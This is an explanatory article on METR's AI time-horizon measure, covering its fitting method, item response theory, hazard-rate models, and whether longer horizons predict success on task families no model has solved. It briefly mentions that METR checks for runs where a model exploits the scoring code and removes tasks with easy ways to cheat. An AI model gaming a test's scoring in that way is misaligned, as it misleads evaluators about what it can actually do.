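# Does a longer AI time horizon predict success on task families that AI has never mastered?

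## What a time horizon measures and what it leaves open

An AI model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, introduced the measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). The paper found that horizons had grown roughly exponentially, from 2 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. By March 2026 the longest horizon METR had measured was about 12 hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The measure is useful because it puts all these models on one scale. Most AI tests are far too hard for early models and trivial for later ones, so no single test can track progress for long.

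Forecasters extend the time-horizon trend to work that no model can yet do. METR sorts its tasks into families. Tasks in a family share a setting and required skills but differ in detail or size, such as making a 3×3 crossword and making a 5×5 crossword. A horizon can lengthen through broader competence, which is success on families where earlier models failed, or through deeper competence, which is more reliable success, or success on longer tasks, in families that models had already partly solved. The trend supports a forecast about a never-mastered family, one on which no model so far succeeds reliably, only if it reflects broader competence.

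### How METR arrives at the number

METR first hires professionals to do the tasks and times them. They work in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, have about five years of experience on average, and generally get the same instructions and tools as the models. They earn bonuses for finishing a task and for doing it quickly. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, an average that keeps one very slow person from dominating the result.

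The timings exclude failed human attempts. Kwa and colleagues argue that people often failed for reasons irrelevant to a model, such as boredom or a pay scheme that made it sensible to guess and move on. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) took failures into account in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and got horizons 28–47% longer. Many tasks have no usable human timing, so an expert's estimate is used instead. This is most common among the longest tasks, which matter most for forecasts. METR (2026), in its January release of an enlarged set of tasks, had human timings for only 5 of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more.

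METR deliberately measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, the host Daniel Filan pointed out that multiplying two-digit numbers by hand and solving a simple differential equation may take equally long for people who can do them, though far fewer people can do the second. Rein, a METR researcher, replied that METR wants to factor out expertise. He said models were already solving olympiad problems while struggling with errands such as booking a flight, and he hoped that length would more closely reflect the number of actions a task requires. A task can therefore be short on this scale and still be very hard for a model.

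Each model then attempts each task several times, about eight in the original study and six in METR's more recent routine. It works inside a scaffold, a program that passes its commands to a computer and returns the results. Code scores every run. Where a task gives partial credit, METR sets the pass mark at a human level of performance. METR staff also look for runs in which the model earned its score by exploiting the scoring code.

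METR then fits a curve to the results of each model. If p is the chance of success and t the human time, the curve is

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂(t)

The left side is the log-odds of success. α sets the model's general level, and β is how much the log-odds fall each time the human time doubles. If β is 0.42, for instance, each doubling cuts the odds by about a third. The log-odds are zero at p = 50%, so the horizon is the t at which log₂(t) = α/β. METR gives each task in a family of n tasks a weight of 1/√n so that large families do not dominate the fit.

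The method is related to item response theory (IRT), which estimates the ability of test takers and the difficulty of questions together from right and wrong answers. METR simplifies this by setting a task's difficulty equal to the logarithm of the time humans take to complete it. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) drops that assumption and estimates difficulty from the data. Difficulty for models rose with human time overall but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Growth in the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than growth from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

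### What the suite contains

METR computes horizons from a fixed collection of tasks, its task suite, which held 228 tasks in 79 families after it was enlarged in January 2026. Of these, 66 are single steps that take a person seconds, such as choosing which of four files most likely contains a password. Another 157 come from HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning problems that take from about a minute to 30 hours. One nine-minute HCAST task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and another, which takes just under an hour, is to write a script that converts data between two formats by working out the rules from examples. The last five tasks in the suite are day-long research-engineering problems in machine learning.

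Rein gave three reasons why the tasks lean heavily towards software. METR worries most about dangers that arise through software, hacking and AI research, developers concentrate their own efforts there, and programs can check the answers. The need for automatic checking shapes the whole suite. The tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, involve no cooperation or competition, and seldom fail because of a single mistake. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness" common in real work. The average score was 3.2 and no task exceeded 8, while they estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each extra point was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than human time alone would predict. Success rose at a similar pace on the messier and cleaner tasks, which gives some support to extrapolation, but none of the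 tasks was as messy as writing a good research paper.

METR has begun to fill the gap. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published its latest update on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review.

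### What METR says the number does not mean

The hours in a four-hour horizon describe how long the task takes people, not how long the model works. Models usually finish much faster. The horizon also doesn't mean that the model can do half of whatever an employee does in four hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its running page of results, compares the people it timed to new hires or freelancers who lack the background that a colleague would have. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors without such background needed 5 to 18 times as long on real issues from one of METR's own code repositories as the staff who maintained it.

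The figure is also imprecise. In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and stressed that the error bars should be taken seriously. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with the 228-task suite. A 50% success rate is also a low standard for work that somebody depends on. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours for 50% success but only a little over an hour for 80% success.

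### Three questions about a new family

Suppose a forecaster knows how long people take to do a family of tasks outside the suite. Whether a model's time horizon helps predict its success on those tasks depends on where the family came from.

A new task family may be drawn in the same way as the old ones, as another batch of self-contained software problems that METR happened not to include. The time-horizon curve is meant for this case. Nguyen and Fithian define the horizon using the average chance of success on all tasks of length t in some population from which the suite is a sample. That average also applies to a new draw from the same population. METR checks its curves by fitting them with one family left out and then predicting the results on that family. The weakness of this approach is that nobody has defined the population precisely. When METR added 73 tasks to the suite, removed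 15 and revised others in January 2026, the estimated horizon of GPT-5 rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR concluded that the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

The task family may instead belong to a domain other than software, such as law or laboratory biology. The software curve contains no data on that domain, so someone has to measure a new curve. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

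In the remaining case, the forecaster chose the family because models have always failed it, though its domain may be familiar. The time-horizon curve gives an average over easy and hard tasks of the same length, and that average no longer applies once someone has picked out the failures. For example, one of the repository issues that Kwa and colleagues tried asked for simple comments in ten Python files. It took a maintainer less than five minutes and a contractor about an hour and a half. Three models, including one with a measured horizon of 39 minutes, failed it in all of about 30 runs. An hour and a half is long for such models, so failures were to be expected, but the curve would not have predicted that every run would fail.

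Forecasts about automating research or whole occupations often concern task families that AI has never mastered, because the interesting work is what models cannot yet do. People easily mistake them for forecasts about new tasks drawn from the same distribution as those already measured.

### Two models with the same horizon

Two hypothetical models have the same success rate at every task length. The "even" model has that chance of solving each task of that length, while the "patchy" model always solves that share of the tasks and never solves the others.

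| Human time | Successful runs, both models | Even model, on a task it has always failed | Patchy model, on a task it has always failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 90% | 90% | 0% |
| 1 hour | 70% | 70% | 0% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 16 hours | 30% | 30% | 0% |

Both models have a 4-hour horizon, and METR's fitting procedure cannot distinguish them. For each task, it adds S·log(p) + (1 − S)·log(1 − p) to a total, where S is the observed success rate and p is the rate the curve predicts, then picks the curve that makes the total largest. Because p depends only on human time and the formula is linear in S, tasks of the same length and weight affect the result only through their average S. A model that always solves half of these tasks and never solves the other half gets the same curve as one that solves each task 50% of the time. A logistic curve does not pass exactly through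 the four rates in the table, and with equally many tasks at each length, the best fit crosses 50% at about 4.2 hours for both models. The confidence interval would be wider for the patchy model because its results depend more on which tasks METR happened to include.

On a new 4-hour task drawn the same way as the old ones, both models have a 50% chance of success. But on a 4-hour task that the model has always failed, the even model still has a 50% chance on the next run, because its earlier failures were bad luck, while the patchy model has no chance.

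Repeated runs can distinguish the two kinds of model, because an even model would fail a 4-hour task six times out of six in only one of 64 cases. If a third of the 4-hour tasks show six failures out of six, the model cannot be even. METR places real models somewhere between the extremes. GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks near its horizon, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. METR's public data allow a closer look, as *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) counts 24,008 distinct runs in them for the 228-task suite.

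A model can fail at many tasks without failing at every task in any one family. If its failures are spread across families, it already succeeds at some tasks in each, and further progress can come entirely from improving within those families. If its failures are concentrated in certain families, it may solve nothing in them, and a longer horizon has to come either from first successes in those families or from longer tasks in the families where it already succeeds.

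The difference affects forecasts as soon as the trend is extended. If each model has a successor with a 16-hour horizon and a curve of the same shape, both successors will have a 70% success rate on 4-hour tasks. That is about nine months of progress at METR's January 2026 estimate of one doubling about every 131 days. If the models are even, the chance of success is also 70% on a 4-hour task that the old model always failed. If they are patchy, and the new model still solves everything the old one did, the rise from 50% to 70% must come entirely from tasks the old model failed. Out of every 100 4-hour tasks, the new model solves 20 of the 50 that the old one failed, so its chance of solving any given one of those 50 is 40%.

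Even 40% is an average over all the 4-hour tasks in the population that the older model failed. A forecaster usually cares about one family of these tasks, often chosen for a feature the failures may share, such as the lack of an automatic check or the need for unwritten background knowledge. If the new successes all came from other families, the newer model's chance of success on that family could still be zero, even with a horizon four times as long.

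## What theory says about tasks that no model has solved

Exam designers developed item response theory to predict how a person will do on one question from that person's answers to others. METR's curve is a version of this theory. The theory's formulas also show what information a forecaster needs from outside the data when nobody has yet answered a question correctly.

### Ability and difficulty on one scale

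The simplest of these formulas is the Rasch model. It gives each test taker a number for ability, θ, and each question a number for difficulty, b. The log-odds of a correct answer are the gap between them:

log(p / (1 − p)) = θ − b

In the Rasch model, the chance of success is 50% when ability equals difficulty, and a gain in ability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every task. Suppose an old AI model solves a task in 30% of runs and a new one in 50%. The odds rise from 3:7 to 1:1, a factor of 2.3. On a much harder task, where the old model succeeds 1% of the time, the same factor takes the new one to 2.3%. The chance of success can be tiny but never zero, so the Rasch model cannot represent a task that an AI model cannot do at all. It treats an unsolved task as a hard one, on which any gain in ability raises the chance of success.

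The two-parameter model adds a slope, a, for each question:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a(θ − b)

The slope, which exam designers call discrimination, measures how sharply the odds of success rise with ability. Tasks with the same success rate today can therefore improve by different amounts as models get better. If the old model solves two tasks 1% of the time each, the gain in ability from the example above takes the new model to about 5% on the task with a slope of 2, but only to 1.5% on the one with a slope of 0.5.

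In an appendix, Kwa and colleagues compare METR's curve with this formula. The match is plain once the curve contains the horizon, h, explicitly:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β(log₂ h − log₂ t)

The logarithm of the horizon replaces ability, and the logarithm of human time replaces difficulty. (The α in the earlier version of the curve equals β · log₂ h.) METR also uses one slope per AI model, whereas the standard formula uses one per question. This keeps the number of parameters down, because the suite has many more tasks than models, and makes each model's horizon independent of how the others did. But the curve then cannot represent a task family where, as models improve, success rates rise faster or slower than in other families with tasks of the same length.

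In its March note, METR compared about a dozen curves, and one with a single slope for all AI models best predicted results on task families left out of the fit. With a single slope, METR's curve is a Rasch model in which a task's difficulty is based on how long it takes humans.

### When every model fails

Test takers who all score zero are at the test's floor, where their scores can't be used to compare their abilities. GPT-3 was at the floor on METR's longer tasks, solving none of the HCAST problems and none of the day-long research-engineering ones. METR wrote its single-step tasks partly to measure such early models, and GPT-3 got 65% of them right.

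Easier tasks make it possible to measure a weak model's ability, but they don't show how difficult a hard task is. Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o each solved between 23% and 30% of the HCAST tasks in the original study and none of the research-engineering problems. Nobody could have told from those zeros whether the problems were slightly or far out of reach. OpenAI's o3 later solved them in 40% of runs.

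The mathematics of the floor is short. If model 1 fails a task in all n₁ of its runs, model 2 in all n₂, and so on, the probability of that record is

L(b) = (1 − p₁)^n₁ · (1 − p₂)^n₂ · …

where each p is that model's chance of success if the task has difficulty b. Every p falls as b rises, so L(b) keeps growing towards 1 and never turns down. The difficulty that fits the record best is infinite. The failures put a lower bound on the difficulty but give no estimate of it.

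The lower bound on a task's difficulty is also weak. If a model fails all six attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 39% at the 95% confidence level. The limit falls to 22% after twelve straight failures and about 10% after thirty, and it takes roughly 300 to get below 1%. On METR's curve with a slope of 0.42, a model has a 39% chance on tasks about twice as long as its horizon and a 22% chance on tasks eight times as long. Six straight failures therefore show only that the task is at least as hard, for that model, as a typical task twice as long as its horizon. Failures by much weaker models add almost no evidence, since those models would have failed anyway.

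Any prediction beyond this bound has to come from an outside variable or from a prior, which is what the forecaster believed before seeing the runs. METR uses human time as its outside variable. Nguyen and Fithian combine human time with a prior, estimating each task's difficulty from its runs and from the typical difficulty of tasks that take humans that long. When every run of a task has failed, only the typical difficulty keeps the estimate finite.

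Human completion times are a noisy measure of task length. In its March note, METR estimated that 80% of single human timings fall within a factor of about 3 of the task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of 4. Errors of that size probably make the longest tasks look longer than they are, because tasks with overestimated times are more likely to end up at the top of the range. Predictions about long tasks also depend on results on short ones, because the same curve is fitted to both. When METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the fitted curve became steeper and the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved.

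Some collections of tasks show no link between time and difficulty. In its January note on the limits of the measure, METR cites SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs with real prices. OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price, which should roughly track the hours it takes, and a model's success rate, and METR's Thomas Kwa wrote that he still did not know why. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) treats a horizon as meaningless if the fitted slope is below 0.25, because human time then predicts success too weakly. Nguyen and Fithian point out that even in software, tasks longer than today's are not guaranteed to follow the same relation between time and difficulty.

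### When a task needs a second skill

Multidimensional IRT gives each test taker several abilities instead of one. In its most common form, they add up:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d

Here d is the difficulty, and a₁ and a₂ set how much each ability counts. Psychologists call this form compensatory, because enough of one ability makes up for a lack of the other. In the non-compensatory form, the test taker needs both, and the chances multiply:

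p = p₁ · p₂

Each factor depends on its own ability and its own difficulty. In an invented example, a family of tasks requires a model to write a program and then judge from the screen whether its display looks right. The old model gets the programming right 30% of the time and the new one 50%, but both judge the screen correctly only 1% of the time. Overall success rises from 0.3% to 0.5%, and perfect programming would raise it only to 1%. A horizon measured on programming tasks would lengthen considerably, but this family would remain practically unsolved.

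Something similar has happened with real models. Most of METR's tasks involve only text. In January, METR reported that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, partly because models perceive images poorly. These horizons were still measurable, so perception was a weak skill rather than an absent one.

*How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 blog post by shash42, describes a possible case in METR's suite. METR had estimated a 59-minute horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, yet the model solved almost 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours. It failed all six of the tasks that take two to four hours, which pulled the curve down. Most of the six were cybersecurity tasks, and the author suspects that is why the model failed. A model weak in cybersecurity would produce this pattern, and a single ability estimate would represent that weakness as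 a slightly shorter horizon on all tasks. But six tasks is a small sample, and a model with a 40% chance of solving each one would fail all six about one time in twenty.

A formula with one ability can fit very well even when tasks need several, as long as those abilities rise together. If each new model is better than the last at both programming and perception, one number can summarise both. The formula goes wrong only when one ability lags behind. If AI abilities do rise together, a single dimension, called the general factor, should account for much of the variation across many tests.

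An ability that every model lacks is especially hard to detect, because every model scores zero on all the tasks that need it. Statistical methods identify separate abilities by comparing test takers who are strong in one and weak in another, but on these tasks the models' scores don't differ. So even if a single ability explains the results on tasks that some models solve, that is poor evidence that an unsolved family needs only that ability. One of Nguyen and Fithian's conditions for a valid time horizon is that a single ability and a single difficulty are adequate, but they assume this without testing it.

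### What a run of failures is worth

A calculation with invented numbers shows how far a record of failure should lower a forecast. A family of 4-hour tasks is either "ordinary", in which case the old model succeeds in 30% of runs and the new model in 50%, or "blocked", in which case both always fail. Before seeing any runs, the forecaster gives the family an 80% chance of being ordinary, so the new model's expected success rate is 0.8 × 50% = 40%.

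The old model now fails n times in a row. An ordinary family produces that record with probability 0.7ⁿ and a blocked one with certainty, so by Bayes' rule

P(ordinary | n failures) = 0.8 · 0.7ⁿ / (0.8 · 0.7ⁿ + 0.2)

After six failures, the chance that the family is ordinary is 32%, and the new model's expected success rate falls to 16%. After twelve failures, those figures fall to 5% and about 3%. But a single success by the old model would rule out a block and raise the new model's expected success rate to 50%.

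This assumes that runs are independent, but real runs are correlated. An old model that averages 30% success on ordinary families may do much better on some than on others, so its runs on any one family tend to agree. METR tried a version of its curve equivalent to a correlation of 0.1 between runs. Nguyen and Fithian found that real runs agree far more often than independent runs would. The table shows the new model's expected success rate for different correlations between the old model's runs.

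| Failures by the old model | Independent runs | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 37% |
| 3 | 29% | 30% | 34% |
| 6 | 16% | 22% | 32% |
| 12 | 3% | 11% | 30% |

With a correlation of 0.5, the last six failures add little information, because they mostly repeat the first six. The two right-hand columns also put the new model's chances somewhat high, because they assume that whatever made the old model's runs agree was peculiar to that model. If the runs agreed because the tasks are unusually hard, the new model faces the same difficulty and its chances are lower.

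The forecaster's starting belief matters just as much. If they initially think a block is as likely as not, the expected success rate is 25% before any runs and 5% after six independent failures. METR's suite may be a poor guide to the right starting belief. According to METR's January note, benchmark developers mostly make tasks that models cannot do yet but may manage in a year or two, which should leave out many of the lasting blocks. Someone who asks about a family because no model has solved it therefore has reason to start with a higher chance of a block than METR's suite would suggest.

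The calculation also assumes that a block persists from the old model to the new one. If each new model instead has a 50% chance of removing the block, and the family then becomes ordinary, the forecast is 33% instead of 16% after six independent failures, and 26% instead of 3% after twelve. Further failures by the old model never lower the forecast below 25%. Once it is nearly certain that a block exists, more runs of the old model are of little use, and the forecaster needs to know how often new models remove blocks.

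A new model can solve tasks that its predecessor always failed. According to METR's March note, Claude Opus 4.5 failed three of the suite's public tasks in every run. Its successor, Opus 4.6, solved one of them in every run and another in 83% of runs, but still always failed the third. The 83% task was in symbolic regression, where the model must work out a hidden function while probing it sparingly. Kwa and colleagues had earlier named symbolic regression as one of the hardest kinds of task for its length.

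These three tasks are not a representative sample, though. METR looked at them because leaving out the public tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about 7. Opus 4.5 may also have had some chance of success all along, since a model with a 20% success rate fails six times in a row about one time in four.

### Steady errors or a missing skill

The words "ordinary" and "blocked" leave open why a model fails. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), revisits an explanation that he had proposed earlier, the constant hazard rate. On this account, an AI model runs the same risk of failing in every minute of human time, however far into the task it is. Its chance of success is

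p = 2^(−t/h)

The horizon h works like a radioactive half-life, in that the chance of success halves each time the task gets longer by h. One reason to expect this is that a task may be a chain of steps that must all go right. If a 4-hour task amounts to two 2-hour tasks in a row, the chance of completing it is the square of the chance of completing a 2-hour task.

Lower error rates then raise success on every task, with the largest relative gains on the longest tasks. If the error rate per minute halves, the horizon doubles, for example from 4 hours to 8. Success then rises from 84% to 92% on 1-hour tasks, from 6% to 25% on 16-hour tasks, and from 0.4% to 6% on 32-hour tasks. A model may have never succeeded on a task family simply because the tasks are long. In that case, a forecaster needs only the time the tasks take humans and the trend in horizons to predict when models will solve them.

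If a task needs a skill the model lacks, the formula becomes p = q · 2^(−t/h), where q is the chance of getting through the part that needs the skill. When q is zero, p is also zero, so improving the model's other abilities doesn't raise its success rate until it acquires the skill. The success rate then jumps to the level those other abilities allow. For a family of 16-hour tasks, the two accounts predict the following.

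| Horizon on other tasks | Constant hazard | Skill still missing | Skill acquired at the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| 8 hours | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 32 hours | 71% | 0% | 71% |

Results on one task family easily distinguish the two accounts, but an average over many families does not. If every step of every task needs a skill drawn at random from a large pool, and a model lacks 2% of the skills, a 34-step task avoids all the missing skills with probability 0.98³⁴, or about 50%. The average success rate then falls exponentially with length, as it would with a constant hazard, even though the model always solves about half of the 34-step tasks and never solves the rest. This is the "patchy" model from the earlier example. A good fit between an exponential curve and METR's averages therefore supports both accounts equally.

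In this imaginary world, a longer horizon does come from broader competence. A successor that lacks only 1% of the skills has a horizon of 69 steps, twice as long, and solves 42% of the 34-step tasks that the old model always failed. But that figure holds only if the new skills are a random half of the ones the old model lacked. If developers can train some skills far more easily than others, the success rate on families that need the harder skills stays at zero while the average improves.

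The strongest evidence against a constant hazard comes from Hamilton (2026), who fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, p = 2^(−(t/h)^κ), where p is the chance of success, t is the task's length, and h is the length at which that chance is 50%. The hazard is constant if κ is 1 and declines as the task goes on if κ is below 1. Hamilton found that κ was below 1 for every model, between about 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models, and about 0.37 for humans. Ord accepted the correction. He noted that κ had changed little from model to model, and that progress had come from a lower hazard throughout the task.

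The correction matters a lot for tasks longer than the horizon. The next table compares the constant hazard, a Weibull curve with κ = 0.6, and METR's logistic curve with a slope of 0.42, close to the slope implied by Opus 4.6's horizons at 50% and 80% success.

| Human time, as a multiple of the horizon | Constant hazard | Weibull | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ | 84% | 74% | 70% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
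| 4 | 6% | 20% | 30% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted METR's data better for seven models and the logistic curve for another seven, so the data do not settle which is right. The choice of curve also affects how much a forecaster can learn from failure. If the true chance of success at eight times the horizon is 0.4%, six failures are almost certain with or without a block, so they are almost no evidence of one. If the chance of success is 22%, a family without a block would produce six failures only about 22% of the time, so six failures are some evidence of a block.

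Mixing tasks of different difficulty can produce a declining hazard, so the decline does not prove that models become more reliable as they work. Suppose a model's half-life is 2 hours on half of the tasks and 8 hours on the other half. Its average success rate at 4 hours is 48%, close to the 50% predicted by a single half-life of 4 hours. At 16 hours its average is 13%, while the single half-life predicts 6%. The hazard is constant within each task and appears to decline only because the runs that survive longest are mostly on the easier tasks. Hamilton acknowledges that length and difficulty are nearly impossible to separate in METR's data.

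Another weakness of treating a task as a chain of steps is that models can recover from mistakes. When Kwa and colleagues read samples of failed runs, they attributed 12 of 31 failures by a version of GPT-4 to repeating an action that had already failed, but only 2 of 32 failures by o1. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried several times to edit a file with a command-line tool and made things worse, then succeeded by rewriting the whole file. Better recovery lengthens the horizon without making individual steps more accurate.

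The same run is some evidence against the missing-skill account, because the model could not do the edit one way and found another. Many skills have substitutes, so a model is blocked from a family only if every way to succeed requires something it lacks. The account also risks being circular, since anyone can explain a string of failures afterwards by naming a skill that the model must have lacked. And failing a handful of runs does not show that a model's success rate is zero. A model with a 2% success rate would usually fail all of its first six attempts, but it would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts.

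A forecaster can avoid the circularity by naming the skill in advance and building short tasks that need it. Suppose a model with a 4-hour horizon fails every attempt at a family of 16-hour tasks. With a constant hazard, it should solve a 30-minute version about 92% of the time. If it lacks the skill, it should fail the short version every time. A few runs would distinguish the two cases.

It is hard to tell which tasks count as short. OpenAI's o1, with a horizon of 39 minutes, scored zero in all eight of its runs on the earlier example of comments in ten Python files. If the task's length is the contractor's time of 93 minutes, a constant hazard gives o1 a 19% chance of success per run. Eight independent failures would then happen about 18% of the time, so they are not evidence that o1 is missing a skill. If the length is the maintainer's time of five minutes, the chance per run is about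 92%, and eight failures would be practically impossible. Kwa and colleagues thought that the models could use the tools but struggled with the wider context of a real codebase. The maintainer had that context and the contractor didn't, so whether o1 appears to be missing a skill depends largely on whose time is used.

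## Run-by-run results in METR's task suite

Repeated runs show how close real models come to the even and patchy extremes. According to METR's results page, GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at the time. GPT-5 therefore got the same result in every run on about two thirds of these tasks. Given six runs per task, an even model with a 50% chance on each task would get the same result in every run on only about 3% of them.

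These proportions give a rough forecast for a seventh run if each task had six runs and GPT-5's chance of success varies between tasks according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. The symmetrical beta distribution that produces three equal thirds puts most tasks close to 0% or 100%. If GPT-5 has failed a task in all six runs, its chance of success on the next is then about 3%, much nearer the patchy model's zero than the even model's 50%. The correlation between its runs on a task is about 0.7 in this calculation, far above the 0.1 that METR tried in its March note.

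Errors in the human times explain little of this pattern. A task labelled as two hours may actually take people 40 minutes or six hours. On a curve with a slope of 0.42, this threefold error moves the chance of success from 50% to 66% or 34%. Such errors also flatten the fitted curve, so the true shift is somewhat larger. But the curve would have to be about three times as steep for a threefold error to produce success rates near 90% and 10%.

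Faulty tasks may explain more of the failures. A bug in a task's scoring code can make every model fail every run, and the results look the same as if the models lacked a skill the task requires. In its January 2026 revision of the suite, METR removed or changed 68 tasks, usually because of a confusing description, an error in the scoring code or an easy way to cheat. GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes was measured before this revision, so some of the tasks GPT-5 always failed may have been faulty.

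Claude Opus 4.6 shows a similar pattern on much longer tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) counts 19 software engineering tasks in the suite that should take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved four of them reliably, ten only some of the time, and five never. With six runs per task, a uniform success rate of about 20% would leave five tasks unsolved, but it would take a rate of about 77% for four to be solved on every run, so no single rate fits both results. Differences in task length are too small to explain this, because METR's curve for the model falls only from about 56% at 8 hours to 36% at 30 hours. Still, Opus 4.6 could improve substantially by solving the ten intermediate tasks more often, without solving any new ones.

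### Separating length, family and task

Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at UC Berkeley, analysed METR's public results for 26 AI models on all 228 tasks in 79 families. Their October 2026 paper starts from a Rasch model with one slope, β, for all the AI models:

log(p / (1 − p)) = θ − βb

As before, θ is ability and b is difficulty. Where METR's curve simply uses the logarithm of human time for b, Nguyen and Fithian build it from three parts:

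b = f(log₂ t) + u + v

The function f turns human time, t, into a typical difficulty. It need not be linear, but it never falls as t rises. The family effect, u, is the same for every task in a family, and the task effect, v, is specific to each task. Both average zero across the suite, and the fit estimates their typical size at each length. A family with a large positive u is harder for AI models than the length of its tasks suggests. If u is large enough, models almost never succeed on the family.

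Nguyen and Fithian added a further parameter to account for how often an AI model's runs on the same task agree. It lets them agree more often than the model's ability and the task's difficulty can explain, as they might if the model happened to know an obscure file format. If a METR-style curve gave the right success rates and runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs would be unanimous (all successes or all failures), mainly because most tasks are far too easy or far too hard for most models. The actual share is 83%, so mixed results are less than half as common as they would be if runs were independent.

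When an AI model fails every run of a task, the failures alone don't show why. The task may be unusually hard for its length, in which case many models will fail every run, and the formula treats that as difficulty. Or the model may have a gap that other models don't, which the formula treats as correlation between that model's runs. The next model may well not have the gap, but a task that is unusually hard for its length will still be hard for it.

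The most important difference between f and METR's straight line is that f is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. When Nguyen and Fithian accounted for this, the estimated horizons of six models from around GPT-4's generation changed substantially, and some moved outside METR's original 95% confidence intervals.

Nguyen and Fithian estimated both abilities and horizons, and METR's published horizons match the ability estimates more closely. After rescaling, the ability estimates account for 99.6% of the variation in METR's figures (R² = 0.996). METR's number may therefore be closer to a measure of overall ability on the suite than to a length of time. Overall ability rises whether an AI model improves on all the task families or only on a few.

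Other analysts disagree about how much the spread in difficulty matters. Moss (2026) argues in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* that the spread makes METR's 80% horizons about ten times too long. In Moss's view, METR's figure describes a task of typical difficulty for its length, and unusually hard tasks lower the average success rate more than unusually easy ones raise it. Nguyen and Fithian also average over the spread, but their curves for the strongest models nearly match a METR-style curve. The alternative curves in METR's March note often lengthened recent models' 80% horizons, by up to a factor of two, rather than shortening them. A tenfold overstatement therefore looks unlikely for the newest models. Moss adds that the correction would shift forecast dates by no more than about a year, because it shortens all the horizons together.

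### What a test on held-out families can show

Nguyen and Fithian checked their formulas by cross-validation. They divided the 79 families into five groups, fitted each formula to four groups and predicted the results on the fifth, repeating this until every group had been held out once. They scored the predictions in 12 ways, such as counting every task equally or every family equally. Both the full formula and a simpler version, which keeps f but leaves out the family and task effects, predicted better than the METR-style curve on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, where the flat stretch matters most. For most individual AI models, the difference was too uncertain to count as an improvement.

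This is good evidence about new families drawn at random from METR's kind of task, but little evidence about families that a forecaster picks because every model fails them. Suppose there are 80 families of 4-hour tasks. A model succeeds half the time in 72 of them, and no model ever succeeds in the other eight, so the model's average success rate is 45%. A curve fitted to most of the families predicts about 45% for the ones left out. That is right on average, because about one in ten of those families also has a success rate of zero. But the curve also predicts about 45% for each of the eight families in which no model ever succeeds.

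Any curve that uses only human time makes the same prediction for a blocked family as for an ordinary family of the same length. All such curves lose accuracy on the blocked families, and even the best of them can be badly wrong there, so comparing the curves with one another does not expose the mistake.

Nguyen and Fithian's full formula could in principle do better, because once the data include a family's failures, the estimate of u rises and the predicted success rate falls for every task in that family. Their cross-validation doesn't test this, since it excludes all runs on the held-out families. METR's own check, which leaves out one family at a time, has the same limit.

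To test forecasts for never-mastered families, an analyst would have to choose families by their record, for example by taking every family that all models released before a certain date had failed, and then score predictions for models released afterwards. Nguyen and Fithian's test and METR's are also weaker than such a test because they predict each model's results on the hidden families partly from its own runs on other families, and a forecaster has no runs from a future model.

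### Splitting a gain into new tasks and reliability

Repeated runs show how much of a newer model's improvement comes from solving tasks that the older model never solved, and how much comes from more reliably solving tasks that the older model sometimes solved. Suppose the older model, A, always solves four of ten equally weighted tasks, solves two half the time and never solves the other four. The newer model, B, always solves the first six, solves a seventh half the time and never solves the last three.

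| Number of tasks | Model A | Model B | Contribution to the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| 2 | 50% | 100% | 10 points |
| 1 | 0% | 50% | 5 points |
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
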